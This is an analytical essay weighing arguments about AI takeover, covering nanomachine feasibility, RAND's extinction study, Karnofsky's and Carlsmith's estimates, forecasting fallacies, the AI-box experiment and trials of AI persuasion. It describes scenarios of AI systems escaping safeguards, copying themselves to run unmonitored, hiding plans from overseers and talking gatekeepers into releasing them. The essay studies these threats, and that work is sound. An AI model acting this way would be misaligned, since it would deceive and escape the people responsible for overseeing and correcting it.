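Even if a factory worked in a cold vacuum, a microscopic machine might not be able to do the same work in a pond. Critics who approach the question from chemistry doubt that it could. They argue that without liquid inside, the machine's parts would stick together, because surface forces are so strong at that scale. But the compounds needed to build diamond are reactive enough to destroy enzymes, so they would need a vacuum, and a machine with a vacuum inside would leak every time it took in material.

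Proteins also shake too violently at room temperature for a rigid arm to use one to place an atom accurately. The machine would still need enzymes to turn air and sunlight into building materials, so it would be an ordinary cell with a mostly unnecessary robot arm. A diamond shell would be hard to open when the machine needed to divide.

Defenders reply that critics consider one change at a time, while a designer could combine changes that solve each other's problems. For example, electricity can cross a sealed wall without letting gas in. A larger system could also leave bulk growth to living cells and use dry machines only for products that cells can't make. The objections seem strong against a free-living machine that has to compete with bacteria, but fairly weak against a factory with pumps and a refrigerator. The Ottawa experiments had pumps and a refrigerator, so they don't test the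 case Yudkowsky describes.

### Algae and aeroplanes

Yudkowsky and Soares use biology to answer the charge that self-replicating nanomachines are fantasy. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that algae are self-replicating factories about a micron wide that run on sunlight. Ribosomes inside them build proteins to order, and trees make wood largely out of air. Nobody disputes this precedent, but people disagree about how far a designer could improve on cells.

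They think the answer is a very long way, because evolution is slow and short-sighted. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage *s*, it takes about

2 ln(*N*)/*s*

generations to spread through a population of *N*. For a 3 percent advantage and 100,000 organisms, that is 768 generations. (For a million organisms they give 2,763, but the formula gives 921. They seem to have switched to a 1 percent advantage.) Evolution also struggles with improvements that need several changes at once. If an improvement needs five genes, each present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have them all. An engineer can make all five changes on the same afternoon.

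The supplement adds that the forces holding a protein in its folded shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This weakness is partly useful, because an enzyme has to flex to grip and release a molecule. A machine made of stiff parts would need another way to do this.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite machines that already outperform biology, such as aircraft, which carry ten thousand times the load of the strongest birds and fly more than ten times as fast. But aircraft and transistors, another of the supplement's examples, don't replicate themselves. They are made in factories with suppliers all over the world. The scenario needs a single machine that replicates itself, as algae do, and also outperforms biology, as aircraft do.

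The table below gives the supplement's figures for replication speed. The last column shows how long 100 doublings would take, which is enough to multiply a population by about 10³⁰. That is roughly the ratio between the mass of everything alive on Earth and the mass of one micron-wide cell.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many algae | 10 to 20 hours | Measurement | 6 to 12 weeks |
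| A recent fast-growing strain | Just over 2 hours | Measurement | Just over 8 days |
| Drexler's designs | 1 hour | Calculation | About 4 days |
| Freitas's air-and-sunlight machines | About 43 minutes, if growth is steady | Worked back from his total | Under 3 days |

Freitas calculated the total time his machines would need to consume all life on Earth, not their doubling time. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that he combined cautious assumptions that push the answer in different directions. They suggest the true limit might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

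The fast algae have not replaced all other life, although their doubling time implies that they could in little more than a week, because they run short of light or nutrients and other organisms eat them. A doubling time describes growth only while supplies last. Drexler's figure is only about twice as fast as the best algae, and some bacteria in a rich broth are faster still, doubling in about 20 minutes. The danger would come from machines that could keep growing where algae stop. A hard casing might protect them from being eaten, but nobody has shown that they could do without scarce elements such as iron, which all known life needs.

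### Thinking instead of testing

titotal's 60 years was an estimate for human researchers. In the comments, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a million superintelligences could do the job in a few years. The two agreed more than one might expect. Kokotajlo was about 95 percent confident that some very general nanofactory was possible in principle, and titotal was at least as confident that something self-replicating could be more impressive than bacteria. On diamond-like machines they differed widely, with Kokotajlo at 80 percent and titotal at no more than 10.

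They also differed on time, though both said they were guessing. Kokotajlo put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50 percent, but the chance of its using diamond-like material at only 5 percent. titotal thought that even a million cooperating superintelligences wouldn't manage it in a few years.

Much of this disagreement is about what fraction of the time goes on laboratory work that no amount of intelligence can shorten. If that fraction is *w*, an infinitely fast thinker could speed up the project by a factor of at most 1/*w*. This would cut titotal's 60 years to 30 if *w* is a half, or to three if it is a twentieth.

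titotal thinks the share is large. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything this complicated, and good approximate simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer. People have to order parts and prepare samples, and then work out what went wrong with the last attempt. Automating the laboratory would help, but somebody would first have to build the automated laboratory.

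Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait. But in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that *w* isn't fixed, because a clever enough researcher can find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one or run many rough tests side by side. They compare software, which programmers test constantly because testing is cheap, with space probes, which engineers design far more carefully because a second launch is expensive.

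Their main example is Einstein. They say that general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, until the eclipse of 1919, and that the delay hardly mattered because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years must run from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight and got half the right value. He corrected it in 1915 by working on the theory, before anyone had successfully measured the bending, which strengthens their example. Even so, a diamond surface can behave in a great many unwanted ways, while general relativity has very few adjustable parts.

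Protein folding offers some evidence for each side. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict a protein's shape. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely succeeded at this without a new experiment for each protein. But it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and no comparable dataset exists for mechanosynthesis.

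Moriarty's difficulties with diamond are equally hard to classify. He had warned in 2004 that even the simplest of the proposed reactions was "practically near-impossible", so an expert could foresee trouble without trying the reaction. But he knew this because so many of his own experiments had failed. An AI that had read about enough failures might know it too, if people had written them down.

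The Ottawa group has since provided a small test of how well calculation predicts what a tool will do. Blue and colleagues calculated the strength of the two bonds that hold the carbon pair during a transfer, one to the tool and one to the chip. They were 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, too close to predict which would break. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts. The group then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, expecting the stronger bond to hold and pull a silicon atom out of the chip. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, though a true failure rate of up to about 2 percent could still produce that record. The calculation was a good guide when the difference in bond strength was large, but the group had to rely on repeated trials when it was small.

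More results like this would bear on both positions, especially if the designers published their predictions before the laboratory started work. titotal's list of unsolved problems suggests other results that would count, such as building a complex structure without the tool getting stuck, or finding the machine a source of carbon and energy. Kokotajlo is less interested in whether any particular design works. He wants estimates of how many experiments, simulations and new ideas the job needs, and how many of each a vast AI workforce could supply. He regards the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess as very little evidence, because people in the nineteenth century couldn't have explained how to build most twentieth-century inventions. That is reasonable, but Yudkowsky chose the example because he thought its feasibility was well supported, so trouble with it should lower confidence in the general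 claim at least slightly.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares rate their own speculation

The ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* features several technologies that don't exist. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call all of them "speculative, in a sense". They are more confident that a superintelligence would approach the limits of physics than that it would use any of these inventions.

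Yudkowsky and Soares then go through the list, and their wording varies with the item. They say researchers are already working on artificial ribosomes. Drones the size of small insects exist, and a superintelligence could "probably" make them much smaller. An advanced civilisation could "likely" find an efficient way to use the hydrogen in stars as fuel, and computers the size of stars are possible "in principle". They give no probabilities or dates, so a reader can see which ideas laboratories have started work on but not how likely Yudkowsky and Soares think each one is.

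They are more explicit about nanomachines on the supplement's nanotechnology page, where they say that physical possibility doesn't guarantee that an early superhuman AI could build them. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and don't expect the testing to take very long. They say the book's argument doesn't depend on this guess, and its takeover story doesn't assume that the AI can build things atom by atom.

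## Step-by-step analyses of AI takeover and extinction

An AI that could build anything atom by atom might still fail to take over the world because it lacked a power supply or because someone noticed what it was doing. A takeover has many requirements, so some analysts list them and judge each in turn.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat", reasoning that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis, and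 didn't count disasters that left survivors.

They examined three threats, beginning with nuclear war. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely leave some people alive, because there are too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed them at whatever burns best, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

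The second threat was disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive:

8.3 billion × 0.0001 = 830,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of people, or all but one in 1.7 million. The team still judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle they found was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

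The third threat was a hotter climate. If an AI only sped up ordinary climate change, people could still live somewhere, perhaps near the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale and hide it from international monitors.

So the team set out to show that nobody could describe an extinction scenario, and described two. The word "conclusively" may save the hypothesis, since both scenarios depend on the AI overcoming obstacles that might well stop it. Vermeer's own summary is that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not completely out of the question. It would need four capabilities:

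- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems behind the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without people, because finishing off the survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

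The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The fourth requirement makes the number of survivors less reassuring. If an AI strikes once and then stops, 830,000 survivors are enough for humanity to continue. But if it can run its own factories and power stations for decades, it doesn't need a disease that kills nearly everyone, because it can kill the survivors later. An AI also wouldn't be limited to RAND's three threats.

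Extinction is also a much stricter test than loss of control. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 9,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. The bombing wasn't the only cause, since German troops had already overrun much of the country. An AI that won in a similar way could leave almost everyone alive and decide later what to do with them. We can learn little from the RAND study about how hard that would be.

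### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asks whether AI systems could overthrow humanity if, "for some weird reason", they coordinated to do so. He drops the premise that critics dispute most by assuming that the systems are no cleverer than people and can do only what a person could do while working remotely from a computer.

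Karnofsky thinks they could, because there would be so many of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one already has the machines to run a great many copies. The number it could run for a year is

copies = (computing used in training) / (computing one copy uses in a year)

Suppose, to take round numbers, that training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

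copies = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million

Drawing on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the company could run several hundred million copies. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. But if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing, the company could run only about three million at first.

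Karnofsky accepts that switching the computers off would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe, for example by recruiting human allies to rent servers for them. He also argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He compares them to hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks we should be worried about such people. He expects warning signs, but many governments that fell to revolutions had them too, and rebels can go from quiet to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

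The argument no longer depends on an AI that is beyond human understanding, but it does depend on hundreds of millions of AIs acting together without any of them revealing the plan, which would be hard for any conspiracy. Karnofsky is open about assuming this, so he has argued only that the AIs could win if they all tried.

Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* also starts by limiting the AI's abilities. It assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that AI can't improve itself very much, and that it manipulates people no better than the best human con artist. The AI still has speed, a perfect memory and superior planning, and Nintil still finds "plenty of risk". Like Karnofsky, Nintil assumes the AI is hostile rather than arguing for it. Its goal is to make Earth uninhabitable, and the people who built it took no precautions.

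Nintil also explains why so few people have written out such scenarios in detail. Many who worry about AI accept a principle that Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. We can be confident that AlphaGo will beat a human opponent at Go without being able to predict its moves. If we can likewise be confident that a superintelligence could take over the world without being able to predict how, there is little point in listing its possible plans, because it will find one that isn't on the list.

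Nintil accepts this as a reason for caution but not as a reason to stop thinking about plans. Someone in the tenth century couldn't have thought of air conditioning, because the physics behind it was unknown. We now roughly know the laws of physics, so there should be fewer such surprises. The comparison with Go has another weakness. AlphaGo begins on an empty board and moves as often as its opponent, whereas an AI on a rented server would face people who own nearly everything.

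### Supplies, hands and rivals

How much that matters depends on where the AI is. Nintil points out that an AI in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one in seventeenth-century London might not do much more. The danger comes from a society in which people can rent computers anonymously and deal with each other through screens. People can therefore reduce the danger by making society harder to attack, which Nintil suspects may be easier than making AI safe.

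The journalist Timothy Lee thinks society is already a serious obstacle. In an essay for his newsletter Understanding AI, he argues that advanced AI won't produce a "singleton", a single system that takes over the world. He expects "a pluralistic and competitive economy" much like the present one.

One reason is that much of what an AI would need to know is in private databases or people's heads, and some of it is skill that workers couldn't put into words. In the discussion under the essay, a defender of this view said that an AI could ask people, but not much faster than a human could. If a stranger began asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, somebody would probably tell the staff to stop answering. A critic replied that large organisations fall for fraudulent emails all the time.

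They also argued about physical testing, as people do about nanomachines. A million AIs might design a rocket very quickly, but somebody has to build and test it. The critic answered that engineers build skyscrapers without letting a few fall down first. That is true, but engineers can learn from a long record of earlier buildings, and the designer of a new weapon may have nothing comparable. The critic's better point was that an AI could run some tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of the people trying to stop it.

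In the "singleton" passage, Lee argues that other AIs are a bottleneck to takeover, because by the time one system is able to attempt it, others will be guarding networks and looking for the same profits. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Billions of highly competent AI agents could exist when the first superintelligence appears, and many of them might get in its way.

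Karnofsky answers that a balance of power protects people only if some of the AIs are on their side, and that if AIs have more in common with each other than with us, adding more makes things worse. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that nobody would know how to steer any of these systems well enough to rely on it. Kraus replies that this may be too pessimistic, and that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The dispute over whether rival AIs would protect people is therefore mostly about whether people can make AI trustworthy, and a better estimate of what AI can do wouldn't settle it.

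The other bottlenecks all slow an AI down, so they are most convincing as objections to scenarios in which it has to act quickly. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AIs have time. Companies run huge numbers of them because it is profitable, and gradually let them operate vehicles, robots and weapons, while the AIs behave well and wait. The AIs wouldn't have to overcome the bottlenecks, because the companies using them would already have done so.

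### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives a probability for the whole story, which neither RAND nor Karnofsky does. It breaks the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
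|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the job |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
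| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier, smaller failures may have made people careful |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may recover control after the first disasters |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | The AIs might create a good future |

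Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percent. This is a looser test than RAND's, because it counts permanent defeat even if everybody lives.

Two of the premises concern capability. Premise 1 asks whether anyone can build AI that is very good at certain tasks. Premise 5 asks whether such AI could beat everyone else, which is what takeover scenarios are supposed to show. Carlsmith gives it only 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is a long way from the defeat of humanity. If the other five numbers stay fixed and *p* is the probability of premise 5, then

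total ≈ 0.128 × *p*

The total is 1.3 percent when *p* is 10 percent and 11.6 percent when *p* is 90 percent. A reader who found the takeover scenarios completely convincing would set *p* to 100 percent and still reach only about 13 percent, or 20 percent if premise 1 were certain as well. To get much higher, the reader would also have to raise the probabilities of the premises about incentives, alignment and deployment. A sceptic who is sure that AI could never win can bring the total to zero by changing premise 5 alone.

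Keeping the other numbers fixed is somewhat artificial, because an AI powerful enough to make premise 5 nearly certain might also be better at looking safe during testing, which would raise the probability of premise 3.

Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he put in the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. A less than twofold difference on each premise is enough to produce that range, since six premises at 46 percent each give about 1 percent and six at 86 percent each give about 40 percent. He also says that his estimate varies with his mood, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

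### The multiple-stage fallacy

Sceptics often say that a takeover depends on too many conditions. An article in Scientific American argues that every doomsday scenario is a long chain of contingencies, and that a break anywhere in it would prevent the disaster. It quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, whose own chain begins with people building human-equivalent AI and that AI coming to understand how it works.

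Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that this sort of reasoning can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent for all six. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers still implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

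Yudkowsky thinks that three mistakes are common. The first is failing to imagine properly that the earlier stages have succeeded. If Trump has won four times, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver thought, and the later stages should look easier. An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Trump has support that the experts have missed, in which case he passes each stage with 95 percent probability. Otherwise he passes each with 45 percent probability. At the start, his chance at any single stage is

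0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.50

exactly as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is

0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.081

which is about five times the 1.6 percent that comes from multiplying six halves. After four wins, his chance of passing the last two is 68 percent, not far from what the markets said.

The second mistake is treating a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. The third is avoiding extreme probabilities. If twenty steps each have a 99 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, all of them will succeed about 82 percent of the time. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90 percent, and so gives each step 90 percent, will get an overall figure of about 12 percent. A motivated sceptic can push the result lower by listing more steps.

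Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was a post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answers that each of his probabilities assumed success at the earlier steps, as he had explained in a footnote. He also says he wasn't ignoring alternatives, because he saw only one serious route to revival. He admits that his first version allowed too much for unspecified failures, and says he corrected this later. On motivated scepticism, he says he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough.

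Kaufman thinks that breaking an estimate into stages is usually a good method. Companies use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and it does much better than guessing the total directly. But those companies can measure each step on thousands of visitors, which nobody can do for a takeover. A better precedent is Tetlock's forecasting tournament, where the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time, according to a participant quoted in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. Other commenters disliked the name "multiple-stage fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an analysis for having stages without finding a mistake in it. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as every stage is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened.

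Carlsmith knew about the objection and tried to allow for it by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent. He again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and was trying to be consistent. He accepts that his total leaves out catastrophes AI could cause even if one of the premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for them. But he thinks an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

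The first mistake Yudkowsky describes would be easiest to make with premise 5. Anyone estimating it has to imagine a world in which companies have released dangerous AI despite earlier warnings, and the AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith writes that things would be "looking dire" by then. A critic could reasonably ask whether 40 percent is high enough for such a world. Raising it to 80 percent would bring the total to just over 10 percent.

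The same trick also works in reverse. Someone can list ten routes to disaster, give each a modest 10 percent, and conclude that the chance of at least one succeeding is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

This assumes the routes are independent. If all ten require the AI to get past its monitors first, and the chance of that is 10 percent, the total probability can't be more than 10 percent, however many routes are on the list.

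### Why a detailed story persuades

Breaking a scenario into steps can make it look too unlikely, while telling it as a story tends to make it look too likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then completely suspend relations that year.

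The second outcome can't be more probable than the first, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion makes the story more convincing because it gives the suspension a cause, even though it also makes the story less probable.

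Each group saw only one version, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself, as some readers point out. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked, in which case the higher number may have been the better one. That objection is fair for this experiment, but it doesn't explain the others. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The students saw both options side by side, and 58 percent chose the second.

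People seem to make this error less often when they think in counts. When students estimated what percentage of the men fitted each description, 65 percent made the error, compared with only 25 percent when the question was how many of 100 men did. A reader of an AI scenario can likewise imagine 100 possible futures and ask in how many of them each new detail is also true.

Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* discusses the forecasters' mistake and warns of futurists "spinning unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tell such a history, about an AI named Sable. In Kraus's summary, Sable gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, runs the copy unmonitored, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents self-replicating nanomachines. If each of these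 seven steps had an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before, the whole sequence would have a 21 percent chance.

The story also assumes that Sable's makers do no real safety testing, that no meaningful regulation exists, and that nobody suspects an AI started the plague. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic for the world of 2025, and even more so for a world with AI as capable as Sable. When the story begins, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

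Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic. In *Resources for Part II*, part of their online supplement, they write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that a few individually plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. But they think nearly all the paths lead to the same outcome. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one, but that they had no room for them. They sketch three other beginnings. In one, a breakthrough lets AI learn much more efficiently. In another, progress stalls for years before somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI gradually spreads through the economy until it could push people aside if it tried.

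This is a sound defence against anyone who attacks a single detail. The psychology partly supports it, because Tversky and Kahneman observed that people who judge by scenarios tend to underrate outcomes that can come about in many different ways, each unlikely. But the defence works only if nearly all paths end badly, and one story can't show that, nor can a hundred written by the same authors on the same assumptions. Each of the three other beginnings still leads to disaster only if the AI wants something people don't and can defeat them. Those requirements are much the same as Carlsmith's premises about alignment and disempowerment, and adding more beginnings doesn't remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, which cover both points.

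They also say openly that they wrote the story to be believable. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that a faster takeover was entirely possible but would have felt less plausible to readers. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that readers would not accept in a novel, so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They tell the story partly because some people find the danger more real once they can picture it. The experiments suggest that picturing a danger does have this effect, which is a reason not to treat the feeling as evidence.

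Unpersuaded readers are invited to write an equally detailed story in which everything turns out well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such stories usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. They may be right, but an optimist's story would also have the same problem as theirs, since each detail that makes a happy ending easier to picture makes that version of it less likely.

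## Experiments on persuasion and inference

Persuading people to help is one of the easier items to test on RAND's list of what an AI would need, because a person can stand in for the AI. Yudkowsky did this in 2002, in what he called the AI-box experiment. Some people had told him that a dangerous AI could stay on a sealed computer and talk to its programmers by text. He answered that it would talk them into releasing it, and they said they could always say no. So he offered to play the AI in a private chat, with a doubter as the gatekeeper, and to pay the gatekeeper $10 if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end.

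### The AI-box experiment

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, when the stake was $20. Both let him out.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for anyone who wanted to try it. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for an agreed time, at least two hours in Yudkowsky's own games, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both then treat the cure as real. Neither may ever reveal what they said. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who read a winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them.

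People then began offering him thousands of dollars to play. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has said only two things about his method, that there was no clever trick and that he did it the hard way.

Others have since tried the AI box experiment. Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games as the AI and lost three. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player also reports giving in, but keeps the method secret, as the rules require.

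Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together won six of their eleven games as the AI. Even if their opponents had been a random sample of people, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent.

The gatekeepers were not a random sample. Yudkowsky initially played only people who favoured boxing AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, which makes his first two wins more impressive. But they also took his ideas seriously enough to argue with him for two hours, which may have made them easier to persuade. He relaxed this policy for the high-stakes games. The one gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game later wrote about going in determined to ignore the money and curious about Yudkowsky's methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

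The secrecy is a bigger problem than the small sample, because it hides whether the winning arguments would work for a real AI. One commenter on LessWrong suggested telling the gatekeeper that if the AI stays in its box, people will conclude that boxing is safe, so anyone who worries about AI ought to let it out. That might well persuade a worried gatekeeper in a game, but a real AI couldn't use it. Transcripts would show how many wins relied on such arguments. Another commenter offered to play a game and have the transcript published, but every would-be AI player backed out.

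The game makes it easier than in reality for the AI to win its release in some ways, and harder in others. The game's gatekeeper risks $10, while a real one might be risking everybody's life. A real laboratory could also let its staff walk away or require several of them to agree to a release, but the game's rules forbid both. On the other hand, a real AI might have months to persuade its gatekeeper, could hand over a working cancer cure, and would be cleverer than the person who plays it.

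Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do count against the claim that no human could change a determined gatekeeper's mind in two hours, at least when little is at stake.

### Trials with thousands of people

In randomised trials of persuasion, researchers assign some people at random to a persuasive conversation and others to a neutral one. The difference between the groups measures the effect of the persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again.

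On average, the persuasive conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

In this trial, giving the models personal information added less than half a point, although many people had feared that AI would tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Telling the models to supply plenty of facts and evidence helped much more, making them 27 percent more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. About 30 percent of the factual claims from the most persuasive setups were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

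Bigger models were only slightly better. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, so a millionfold increase would add less than ten points if the trend held. Nobody knows whether it would hold that far, and other changes can matter more than size. For example, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

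*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who are good at persuasion, which none of the experiments above do. Its 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the 275 debaters and lay people in the paper's first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

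The models' advantage seems to come from the length and speed of their replies. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. A laboratory worried about what its AI might talk people into could impose the same limit, though this would make the AI much less useful.

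Instructions to emphasize facts may not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, the same fact-heavy instructions made three models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13. On immigration, the models raised support by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

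*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The study had 14,779 participants, and signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The setups that changed the most minds weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign.

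The table gives the main effects, each relative to a neutral conversation.

| Outcome | Persuader | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, 2025 trial | AI | 9.4 points | 36 to 42 percent of it left after a month (GPT-4o only) |
| Opinion, 2026 trial | AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Opinion, 2026 trial | People | 7.3 points | None detectable |
| Signing a petition | AI | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | Not reported |
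| Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | AI | 21.3 percentage points | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | Professional fundraisers | 6.6 percentage points | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

### From changing an opinion to opening the box

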